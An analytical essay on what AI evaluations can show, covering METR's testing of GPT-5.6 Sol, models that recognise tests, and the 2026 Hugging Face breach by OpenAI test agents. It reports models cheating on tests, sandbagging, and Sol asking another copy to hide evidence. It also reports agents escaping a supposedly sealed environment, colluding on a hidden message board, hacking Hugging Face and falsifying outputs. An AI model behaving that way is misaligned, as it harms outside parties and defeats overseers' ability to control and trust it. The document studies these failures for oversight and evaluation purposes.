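Elicitation can change a score a great deal. In 2024 METR noticed that GPT-4o often jumped to an unsupported conclusion just before it submitted its work. METR went back over ten failed runs and, wherever the model made such a jump, had it choose again until it did something more sensible. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. A user wouldn't normally have an expert catching the model's worst moves, so the new score may overstate how well GPT-4o works as a product. But a developer could train the fault away, or a determined user could build software to catch it, and the original score doesn't account for either possibility. Later that year METR found that o1-preview did no better than the best public models, but acknowledged that it couldn't confidently put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

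A sound result should also hold up when the test is repeated with small changes, such as a different prompt, harness or scoring rule. Sol's horizon fails this check. Its standard score came with an interval of 5 to 40 hours, but both of the other estimates fall outside it. The interval accounts for chance in which tasks and attempts went into the test, but not for the evaluators' decision about how to treat cheating. METR also thinks that the prompts in its harness and the exact wording of its instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so some of Sol's cheating may be due to the test setup.

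Evaluators can also compare test results with real use. OpenAI monitored Sol's work inside the company and shared incidents with METR, including Sol's attempts to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. Sol also cheated in METR's own tests. OpenAI's incidents came from ordinary work and METR's observations from artificial tasks, so the two are unlikely to share the same flaws. The claim that Sol cheats and sometimes hides it is therefore better supported than any estimate of its time horizon, although METR had to trust OpenAI to choose which incidents to share.

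### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes a model behaves in a test roughly as it would elsewhere. Apollo Research and OpenAI examined that assumption in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), partly by checking the models' written reasoning for signs that they had detected a test. In one experimental training run, this evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

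The same researchers trained o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But they also found that models act covertly less often when they believe they are being tested, so some of the improvement may come from the model getting better at recognising tests.

At 20.6% the direct distortion could still be fairly small. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it believes a situation is real and never when it suspects a test. Evaluators will measure a rate of about 7.9% if it suspects a test in 20.6% of runs, but only 0.5% if it suspects one in 95% of runs, which would make the model look 20 times safer than it is. The count of written mentions may also miss a model that recognises a test without writing so, or include one that mentions a test but behaves no differently.

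When a model can tell it is being tested, tests of ability are less likely to be distorted than tests of conduct, because the model usually has no reason to do worse. The exception is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. METR noticed no deliberate sandbagging in o3's outputs, but OpenAI says in its summary that sandbagging wouldn't necessarily be visible in them.

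METR saw Sol reason substantially about the test environment, but took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved. Training against the chain of thought could teach a model to stop writing down its bad intentions, but OpenAI had refrained from doing this, and its monitoring had caught the incidents. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also catch more worrying tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. That is some evidence, but monitoring that catches clumsy cheating may still miss careful cheating. METR partly concedes this, saying it could become more concerned if future models showed many fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A clean result would then be ambiguous, and METR says resolving this would take deep access to a developer's internal systems, which traditional testing before release doesn't provide.

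### How much access matters

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) reports an Anthropic experiment that directly tested how much deeper access helps. Researchers deliberately trained a model to pursue a bad objective: pleasing the automated graders that score a model's answers during training, even where the graders' known errors rewarded a worse answer. They also trained it not to admit this. Four teams that didn't know the objective then tried to discover it.

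The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all succeeded. They searched the data, questioned the model in unusual ways and used tools that identify concepts in its internal workings. The fourth team failed. It could only prompt the model and read its answers, much as a customer can.

Four teams are too few to measure the value of access, and their skills may have differed. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two. The teams also had one advantage over a real auditor, because they knew that the model had been given something to hide. Even so, the result is a serious problem for tests that rely on prompting alone, since a team that was looking for a hidden objective missed it.

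METR had better access than the losing team, because it could read Sol's raw reasoning and use a less restricted version of the model. But METR worked through OpenAI's interface and doesn't list weights or training data among what it received. If Sol had a hidden objective that it never wrote down, METR would have had little chance of finding it, and METR did not claim otherwise. METR focused on what the model could do, because it thinks limited ability is still the main thing preventing a catastrophic loss of control.

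### Ranking models and certifying one

Flawed tests can still be useful for comparing models. One example is ImageNet, a benchmark on which image-recognition researchers had competed for years. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, with the same source of photographs and similar instructions for the people who labelled them, and then retested models from about a decade of research.

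Every model did worse, by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss equivalent to about five years of progress in the field. The ranking hardly changed, though. The top model dropped to third place, and AlexNet, a much older model, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% but stayed 64th. A model's new score was close to 1.11 times its old score minus 20.2 points, so the better models lost slightly less.

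Recht and colleagues attributed the lower scores to slightly harder images, rather than to researchers having tuned their models to the old ones. Tuning should have made the later models lose the most, because their designers had had the longest to tune them, but those models lost the least. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest of their new candidate images, scores returned almost exactly to their original levels.

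Either version of ImageNet would usually have identified the better of two models, but the choice of version could have determined whether a model met a minimum standard. If a regulator had required 75% accuracy, at least 30 of the models tested would have passed on the old images and none on the new ones, even though the researchers had tried to make the two tests alike.

Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* builds on this case to explain why researchers defend benchmarks that policy experts dismiss. Researchers want to know whether they are heading in the right direction, while policy experts want to know whether a system is fit for use, which requires the absolute score to be meaningful. A developer misled by a benchmark wastes a training run, but a system that wrongly passes a safety threshold can harm people who had no say in the test. A company can also try a product internally before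 deciding, an option regulators seldom have.

Koyejo cautions that the ImageNet result doesn't guarantee other rankings will hold. Developers may train for a particular test to different degrees, models may cheat, and scores may bunch together at the top. Close to half of widely used benchmarks no longer separate the leading models, according to research Koyejo cites.

On ImageNet, an outsider could at least have learned which model was better, but Sol's cheating made its rank uncertain as well as its level of ability. If cheating counts as failure, Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If it counts as success, Sol's time horizon was nearly seven working weeks, which would have put it far ahead of Opus 4.6.

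Certification is also hard because clean test runs cannot rule out rare misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 independent test runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level, or up to 3,000 incidents in a million uses. With 10,000 clean runs, the limit would fall to 300 incidents, but only if the test runs resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both.

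### Which conclusions a test can support

A pre-release test is best at showing that a model can do something. If a model writes a working exploit in a test, it can write that exploit, even if the evaluators had little time or the model knew it was being tested. Sol's cheating is one such finding. Tests can also establish a minimum level of ability, provided that the evaluators exclude successes that came from cheating. Strictly, these findings apply only to the version tested, and OpenAI released a different version of o3 from the one the evaluators tested.

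The same test is weaker evidence that a model can't do something, because a failure may reflect poor tools, too little time or a model that held back. Evaluators can still reach that conclusion if the model's measured ability falls far enough short of what the task requires. METR put the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to nearly six hours, and judged the model a low-risk improvement on earlier ones. Automating AI research involves projects that take people weeks or months, so METR's estimate could have been several times too low without changing its judgement. As models improve, that margin shrinks, and an equally rough measurement can rule out less. For Sol, METR had to rely on the trend and on OpenAI's scores.

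A model can do well on such a test and still be unsafe in general use, and a good result reveals little about aims the model has learned to hide. In its account of the o3 evaluation, OpenAI acknowledges that tests on a fully trained model let outsiders give only limited assurances, and suggests testing during development too. A test of the finished model also comes too late to prevent harm during training or while the developer's own staff are already using the model.

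## The Hugging Face breach and the outside investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI's models did serious harm while the company was still testing them. To find out how well they could hack, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents (copies of a model that use software tools to work through a task) in an environment it believed was sealed off from the internet. Some got out and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of its servers, reached credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

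Most of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose time horizon METR had been unable to determine precisely in June, accounted for roughly 5% of them. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. These figures come from an outside investigation, which *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes in unusual detail.

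### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had detected an intrusion by an autonomous AI system that week, largely by using its own AI. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its network. A day later its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

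OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. Agents began leaving notes for one another during training in May. Late that month, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. On-call staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded a shared service, responders discovered that the agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet by the next day. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

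No external evaluation seems to have given a specific warning of the breach, and the early signals in OpenAI's account all came from its own staff and tools. But outsiders had seen related behaviour. METR had reported that Sol cheated at a record rate, and its *Frontier Risk Report* had documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A careful reader could have predicted that OpenAI's agents would try to cheat on a hard test, but could hardly have predicted that hundreds of them would cooperate to break into another company. OpenAI was also keeping the research model in-house, so the model would never have gone through the outside tests that usually precede a release.

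### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look into the agents' behaviour, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was on contract to METR. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. The agreement of 29 July allowed two days on site, and OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones.

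The return visits improved the evidence a good deal. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They could learn little from that sample about agents that used the message board but stayed out of the attack. After they questioned how OpenAI had built the set, it gave them 1,196 transcripts, found by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts, all with the agents' raw reasoning. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

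They also had the messages themselves and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run experiments on the research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it, including for its own researchers.

The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. They could therefore explain what the agents did but not why OpenAI failed to stop them, which is more important for the public to know when deciding how far to trust the company.

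### Why the agents attacked

The test was ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI's technical report treats the attack as an attempt to find or steal the solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the right string for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to reject a string obtained the wrong way.

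OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes the agents' worry about the scorer, though it still names the search for solutions as a primary driver. The distinction matters because a developer that thinks its agents were stealing answers will guard the answers better. That would have done little here, since the agents already had them.

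Both accounts partly blame the test. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken in the intended way, and an agent given one of these can succeed only by cheating. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The investigators also found that at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained output that an agent had deliberately falsified. All the cases they saw were small, obvious trials. According to Greenblatt's summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents were trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. But the investigators relied mainly on transcripts and could not rule out subtler falsification that they had missed.

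### AI agents as investigators

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the three investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The copies produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than three people could check in six days. One copy missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist.

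Sol also tended to side with the agents it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second copy of Sol review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

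Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators acknowledge they could not rule out that it misled them. This weakens some findings more than others. Several hundred agents plainly joined an attack on Hugging Face, and the company's own records confirm that the attack took place. The agents' usual reasons for joining are less certain, because the investigators relied on Sol to find and summarise the relevant passages. If they had used another developer's model as well, they could at least have checked whether the two readings agreed.

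Outsiders can verify some of this. Hugging Face published its own technical account on 29 July, with code and evidence from its systems, and it has no obvious reason to protect OpenAI. The two companies and the investigators all say the attack ended on 13 July. But the transcripts are still private, so nobody else can check how the investigators interpreted the agents' reasoning.

### What OpenAI could remove

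OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private version included more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They also changed structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

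A more troubling footnote concerns METR's dependence on good working relationships with developers. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in next time. They write that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that no other industry would call such a report independent.

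The commenter is right about OpenAI's power, but the redactions probably kept less from the public than the agreed scope did. The investigators' published report describes agents tampering with records and attacking a company they knew to be off limits. It also fills gaps in OpenAI's own report. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report omits the prompt it gave the agents, but the investigators established that OpenAI had instructed them to use only the intended flaw. However, the public has only OpenAI's account of the missed warnings of May and June.

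The investigation also came too late to influence OpenAI's first decisions. OpenAI began stopping its ExploitGym runs after the alert of 19 July and had halted all training and use of the research model by 25 July, four days before it reached an agreement with the investigators. OpenAI says the investigators informed its analysis, so they may have influenced its later plans for monitoring and training.

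### Whether earlier access would have caught it

Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo proposes placing evaluators inside the company with the same access as an employee. It has an interest in this proposal because it is due to spend four months working inside OpenAI, but the dates support its account of the problem. The agents were already using message boards in May, and the research model was never going to have a final checkpoint for outsiders to test.

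A test of the finished product might have missed the behaviour even in a model that OpenAI released. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the systems around it during ExploitGym. The rate of attacks in this test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. METR's work on Sol is a partial exception to Apollo's argument, because it detected the cheating, though not what the cheating could lead to.

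This evidence makes Apollo's remedy harder to defend. OpenAI's staff had more access than any outsider would have had. They saw the message board in May, the suspicious traffic in June and the seized service in July, but they still restarted the tests. To prevent the attack, an outside evaluator would have needed to see the right records, recognise what they meant and persuade somebody to act. If each step independently had an even chance of success, the evaluator would have had a one-in-eight chance of preventing the attack.

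The first step was harder than it looks in hindsight. The investigators needed $400,000 of computing to make sense of what they found, even though they knew which week to examine and which message board to search for. In May, an evaluator without that knowledge would have been looking for a few stray notes among an enormous number of training runs.

An outsider might have done better at the second step. OpenAI's responders treated the events of early July as a security fault and repaired it. OpenAI says the leaders of that response did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. Someone whose only job was to look for misaligned behaviour could have treated an agent asking strangers for help as a finding in itself. Apollo Research similarly argues that developers know their own training runs far better than outsiders can, but that detecting scheming takes other skills, which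 an evaluator can build by working with several developers.

The best opportunity to prevent the attack was probably the restart on 7 July. OpenAI knew by then that its agents had seized a service, and it spent about two days on repairs before running the same kind of test again. An evaluator with the power to require an explanation of the agents' behaviour before the restart would have had a fair chance of preventing the attack. Access without that power would only have made it possible to catch the attack.

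### When the test does the damage

The breach also shows that testing can endanger outsiders, a risk usually missing from the debate over keeping evaluations, which focuses on money, staff time and false confidence. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests, and it gave the agents far more room to reason than its customers get. Evaluators need this sort of elicitation for a valid result. SecureBio's biology tests relied on it too, but a model answering virology questions has no servers to attack. In a hacking test, the same measures make an escape more dangerous.

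The measurement harmed other companies that had not agreed to it. Besides Hugging Face, the agents got into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and used somebody's account on another service to store files. They also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release, Axios reports. Anthropic's models got onto the internet from test environments the company had thought were sealed, and then into other organisations' systems. METR is now investigating, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

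External testers have had incidents as well. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI has said that incidents involving Britain's AISI and the testing firm Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face breach. That doesn't settle who was at fault in those incidents, but they show that a test isn't necessarily safer when someone other than the developer runs it.

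OpenAI ran ExploitGym itself, so the breach counts more against the testing method than against outside testers. OpenAI could have reduced the danger by removing tasks that might be impossible, watching the agents' reasoning as they worked, and stopping the test at the first alert. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, doubts that such measures will be enough for long. He told Axios that people will find it hard to build a secure box around something far more intelligent than they are.

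Evaluators, however, are also under pressure to build harder tests. Chris Canal runs EquiStamp, an evaluation company that was asked to build a harder hacking benchmark from unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. When Canal raised this problem, one frontier developer suggested that its model could search the open internet for new flaws instead.

If OpenAI could not contain its agents, a nonprofit with a few dozen staff will struggle to contain the same models. That is a good reason to run the riskiest tests in a few heavily guarded places. But developers would own most of those places, so evaluators would depend on them even more for access. A developer could also cite safety as grounds for refusing an outside test, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether the concern was sincere.

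### Investigations and tests compared

An investigation after an incident can establish things that a test cannot. When a test finds that a model might attack a company, people can object that the set-up was unrealistic or that the model was playing along. Neither objection applies to the breach of Hugging Face's servers. The investigation also showed how agents behaved in a group of hundreds, a situation that evaluators had little reason to create.

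An incident investigation is much worse at showing how often something happens. An incident comes to light because it went badly, so it does not show how common such incidents are, and OpenAI's terms kept the investigators from looking for similar cases. Their explanation of the causes is also provisional. To find out whether impossible tasks drove the agents to attack, a researcher would rerun the test without those tasks and compare the results. A tester with access to a model can do this before its release, but the investigators could not because OpenAI had locked the model away.

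Testers need a developer to provide a working model, enough time and good tools, while investigators need complete records that nobody, including the agents involved, has altered, staff who will talk, and someone to admit that an incident took place. In this case, Hugging Face had already disclosed the breach publicly, and OpenAI was forthcoming once it knew. But an incident that harms nobody outside the company could easily stay private.

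METR wants companies to log such incidents routinely and to open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. That would help with less visible incidents, provided companies log them honestly. The LessWrong commenter who objected to OpenAI's control over the report wanted a stronger system, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States. The law would require companies to submit to an investigation of any incident above a set severity.

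Even an investigator with those powers arrives after the harm. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days and could replace the credentials it had lost. But if a model helps somebody release a dangerous virus, no investigation can undo the release, while even a weak test beforehand might prevent it.

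## METR's reviews of whole companies

A review of a whole company can happen before any harm occurs and can cover models the company never intends to release. METR was planning such reviews by late 2025. It wanted to assess each company "as an entity" (METR, 2025) and combine the results into regular public reports on whether the industry was at serious near-term risk of losing control of its AI.

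Someone testing a model mainly needs the model, but someone reviewing a company also needs to know what the company lets its AI agents do unsupervised, who watches them and what happened when they misbehaved. The same model could pose a larger risk at a company that doesn't read its agents' logs than at one that does.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR published its first review of this kind, the *Frontier Risk Report*, in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their best internal models and read the models' chains of thought, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. The four companies also gave METR non-public information about how they used, monitored and controlled those models, some of it through the questionnaire that OpenAI later updated for the Sol test.

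METR grouped its six key findings under means, motive and opportunity: what harm the agents could do, why they might try, and whether they could get away with it. The main conclusion of METR's *Progress Report* (2026) was that agents inside the companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, in which a group of agents runs on its own, on a small scale, without people knowing.

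A fair objection to the report is that METR gave no numerical estimate of the risk. "Plausibly" could mean a 5% chance or a 50% chance, and a board or legislator might respond differently to each. Any number would have rested largely on judgement, because METR had no record of past rogue deployments from which to calculate a rate. But even a rough range would have let readers compare one report with the next, which matters if METR wants to produce them regularly.

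The Hugging Face breach two months later supports the report's conclusion. It differed somewhat from the event METR had described, because OpenAI had started the agents itself, though it hadn't meant them to cooperate. METR had still correctly warned what kind of failure could happen and where, but the warning didn't prevent it.

METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR could publish, but had no editorial control over the rest. These terms were better than those for the Sol test, which let OpenAI block conclusions about risk that relied on private information. But all four companies took part voluntarily, and a company that expects a bad result can decline. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the advocacy newsletter secureainow, argues that Congress should make outside evaluation mandatory.

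### A disagreement over 16 survey answers

METR also reviews risk reports that companies write about themselves. These reviews are narrower but show more clearly what an outsider can correct. According to METR's *Updates*, METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports or sections of them four times in 2026, in addition to its October 2025 review.

One of these concerned Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that they no longer revealed much, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, with modest improvements to its tools.

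Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met this threshold. Five had at first given an answer other than "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. Anthropic followed up with those five and wrote that they had either been forecasting something different or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

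METR expected Anthropic to correct the wording, so it produced an updated version of its review without the objection, though METR (2026) recommends that readers consult the original. METR had also produced two versions of its March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, one for the report as published and another for a revised draft (METR, 2026). Having both versions lets outsiders see what a review was expected to change, which they can seldom do with a model test.

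The correction would have fixed one sentence, and METR's more serious objections remained in both versions. Sixteen people who each saw a 45% chance would have given the same answers as 16 who thought it impossible. Employees could also see from the survey's title that it concerned a higher danger level, and from its introduction that their answers would help rule that level in or out. METR thought this might have encouraged lower estimates. It also pointed out that AI could speed up research dramatically while people still chose the research's direction, so ruling out full automation didn't rule out the danger.

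METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, though it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. Its own tests helped persuade it, as did months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of science. But the evidence from public use couldn't have existed when Anthropic was deciding whether to release the model. METR published its review on 8 May, and neither the review nor Anthropic's report covered the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

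The contract gave Anthropic a general veto over publication of the review. METR was free throughout to tell people that a review was under way, so a veto would probably have attracted attention. Anthropic used neither the veto nor its right to redact. METR says it wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

### How METR measured the acceleration at Anthropic

METR next investigated the possibility it had accused Anthropic of overlooking. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR's staff examined how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR published the results on 5 November, along with a review of the corresponding section of Anthropic's August Risk Report.

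Anthropic supplied most of what METR asked for. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes at length from METR's description of the access, which included scores for unreleased models, measures of computing power used in training, records of how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. METR also conducted about 15 interviews with key staff, on an agreed range of subjects that excluded the most sensitive ones. In its May review, METR had recommended tracking efficiency and spending as early signs of acceleration, and by the autumn it could examine both. The public record doesn't show whether the recommendation led to this access.

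METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In about a year, Anthropic had therefore made roughly as much progress on benchmarks as in the previous two years.

Unreleased models noticeably affected the result. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October. Zvi thinks that someone looking only at released models could still argue that there had been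 a single jump, at Mythos, and no lasting change in pace. An outside tester who sees each model shortly before release would also have had trouble telling a single jump from a lasting change.

METR was confident that computing power for training had not started growing faster, and it very tentatively estimated that the use of AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Staff told METR that AI mostly helped them with their research and seldom made important contributions entirely on its own.

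In informal Slack polls, employees with access to the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. People had answered with little effort, and individual gains don't produce an equal gain for the company. For example, if half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, making the other half 12 times as fast makes the whole project only about 1.8 times as fast.

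METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen between March 2024 and October 2025. It said the true multiple could easily be closer to 1.3 or 3.

### Where METR's team was unsure

Scripps News reports some disagreement within METR. According to a German translation of the report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, most but not all of the staff on the project settled on a rate of about two. Much of the evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. METR had also initially thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research normally yields diminishing returns and depends on ever more computing power, so it would be harder to accuse METR of finding only what it expected.

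The comparison depends heavily on the earlier period, and METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. As a hypothetical example, suppose the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast. If the normal pace for a company in Anthropic's position was 13 points a year, the later rise would be only about 1.5 times the normal pace.

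The index also favours tasks that a computer or another model can grade. Anthropic may have doubled its pace on those tasks but gained much less on work that is harder to define, such as choosing which research questions to pursue. But METR also saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently. If so, a figure for the whole year would understate the current pace.

METR found no clear evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detail.

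### Whether Anthropic had measured the same thing

Anthropic seemed to disagree with METR in its own reports. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. In September it reported no sustained twofold speed-up attributable to AI in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Zvi says the card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

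These findings and METR's doubling measure different things. METR compared Anthropic's current pace with its earlier pace, whatever the cause of the difference, while Anthropic compared its current pace with the pace it would have had without AI, which nobody can observe. METR's 80% estimate allows a rough conversion between the two. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, without AI the pace would be 1.2 times the earlier one. AI would then be making Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast (2 / 1.2).

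| Current pace compared with the earlier period | Pace without AI's 80% share of the increase | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

By this calculation, Anthropic's finding and METR's can both be true at METR's central estimate, but not if the pace has tripled. This result could easily change, though. Anthropic already used AI in its research before October 2025, and if that was making the company 20% faster, the 1.7 in the table becomes about 1.9. The two findings also cover different dates, since METR's estimate is for October and includes models that Anthropic was still training when it wrote its August report.

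The difference in definitions doesn't settle the dispute. METR reviewed both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wasn't writing as a member of the project team, thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic decides whether it has crossed that threshold, because the policy is its own.

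### What the redactions removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether any finding depended on them. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

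The redactions covered the analysis of possible bottlenecks, a detailed description of the data and more precise estimates of the acceleration. The full report also estimated how much of the improvement came from computing power, data and better algorithms. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had told METR to remove.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the decision the same day. He wrote that the exact causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that revealing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the dangers METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

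The worry about a roadmap is plausible for training methods, since a competitor could copy them. It less clearly justifies withholding broad estimates, such as how much of the progress came from better data, though a competitor might use even those to decide where to invest. Outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic's removals were justified without seeing them. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in secrecy, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month.

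The redactions affected some findings more than others. Readers can see that the index rose faster and how uncertain METR was about the rate, although they can't run the unreleased models to check the scores. The claim that AI caused most of the acceleration is much harder to check, because readers would need to know how much other factors contributed. They have even less information for checking the claim about bottlenecks. These two claims matter most for predicting whether the pace will increase further. METR itself says the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

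Relying on METR's judgement also means relying partly on Anthropic. The index is Anthropic's, and two of the company's specialists spent substantial time collecting data, doing analysis and giving feedback. METR had good reason to work with them, since it considered them the best-informed people on the subject. But if they framed a question badly, a reader of the public report would probably not notice. A second reviewer bound by the same confidentiality rules could check METR's reading of the evidence without revealing anything to competitors. Zvi supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

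The redactions don't appear to have softened METR's conclusions. METR reported that AI development at Anthropic had sped up sharply, and said publicly that the company's own report had understated this. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, which suggests that METR confirmed what Anthropic's leaders already believed, but the public still got new information from someone outside the company.

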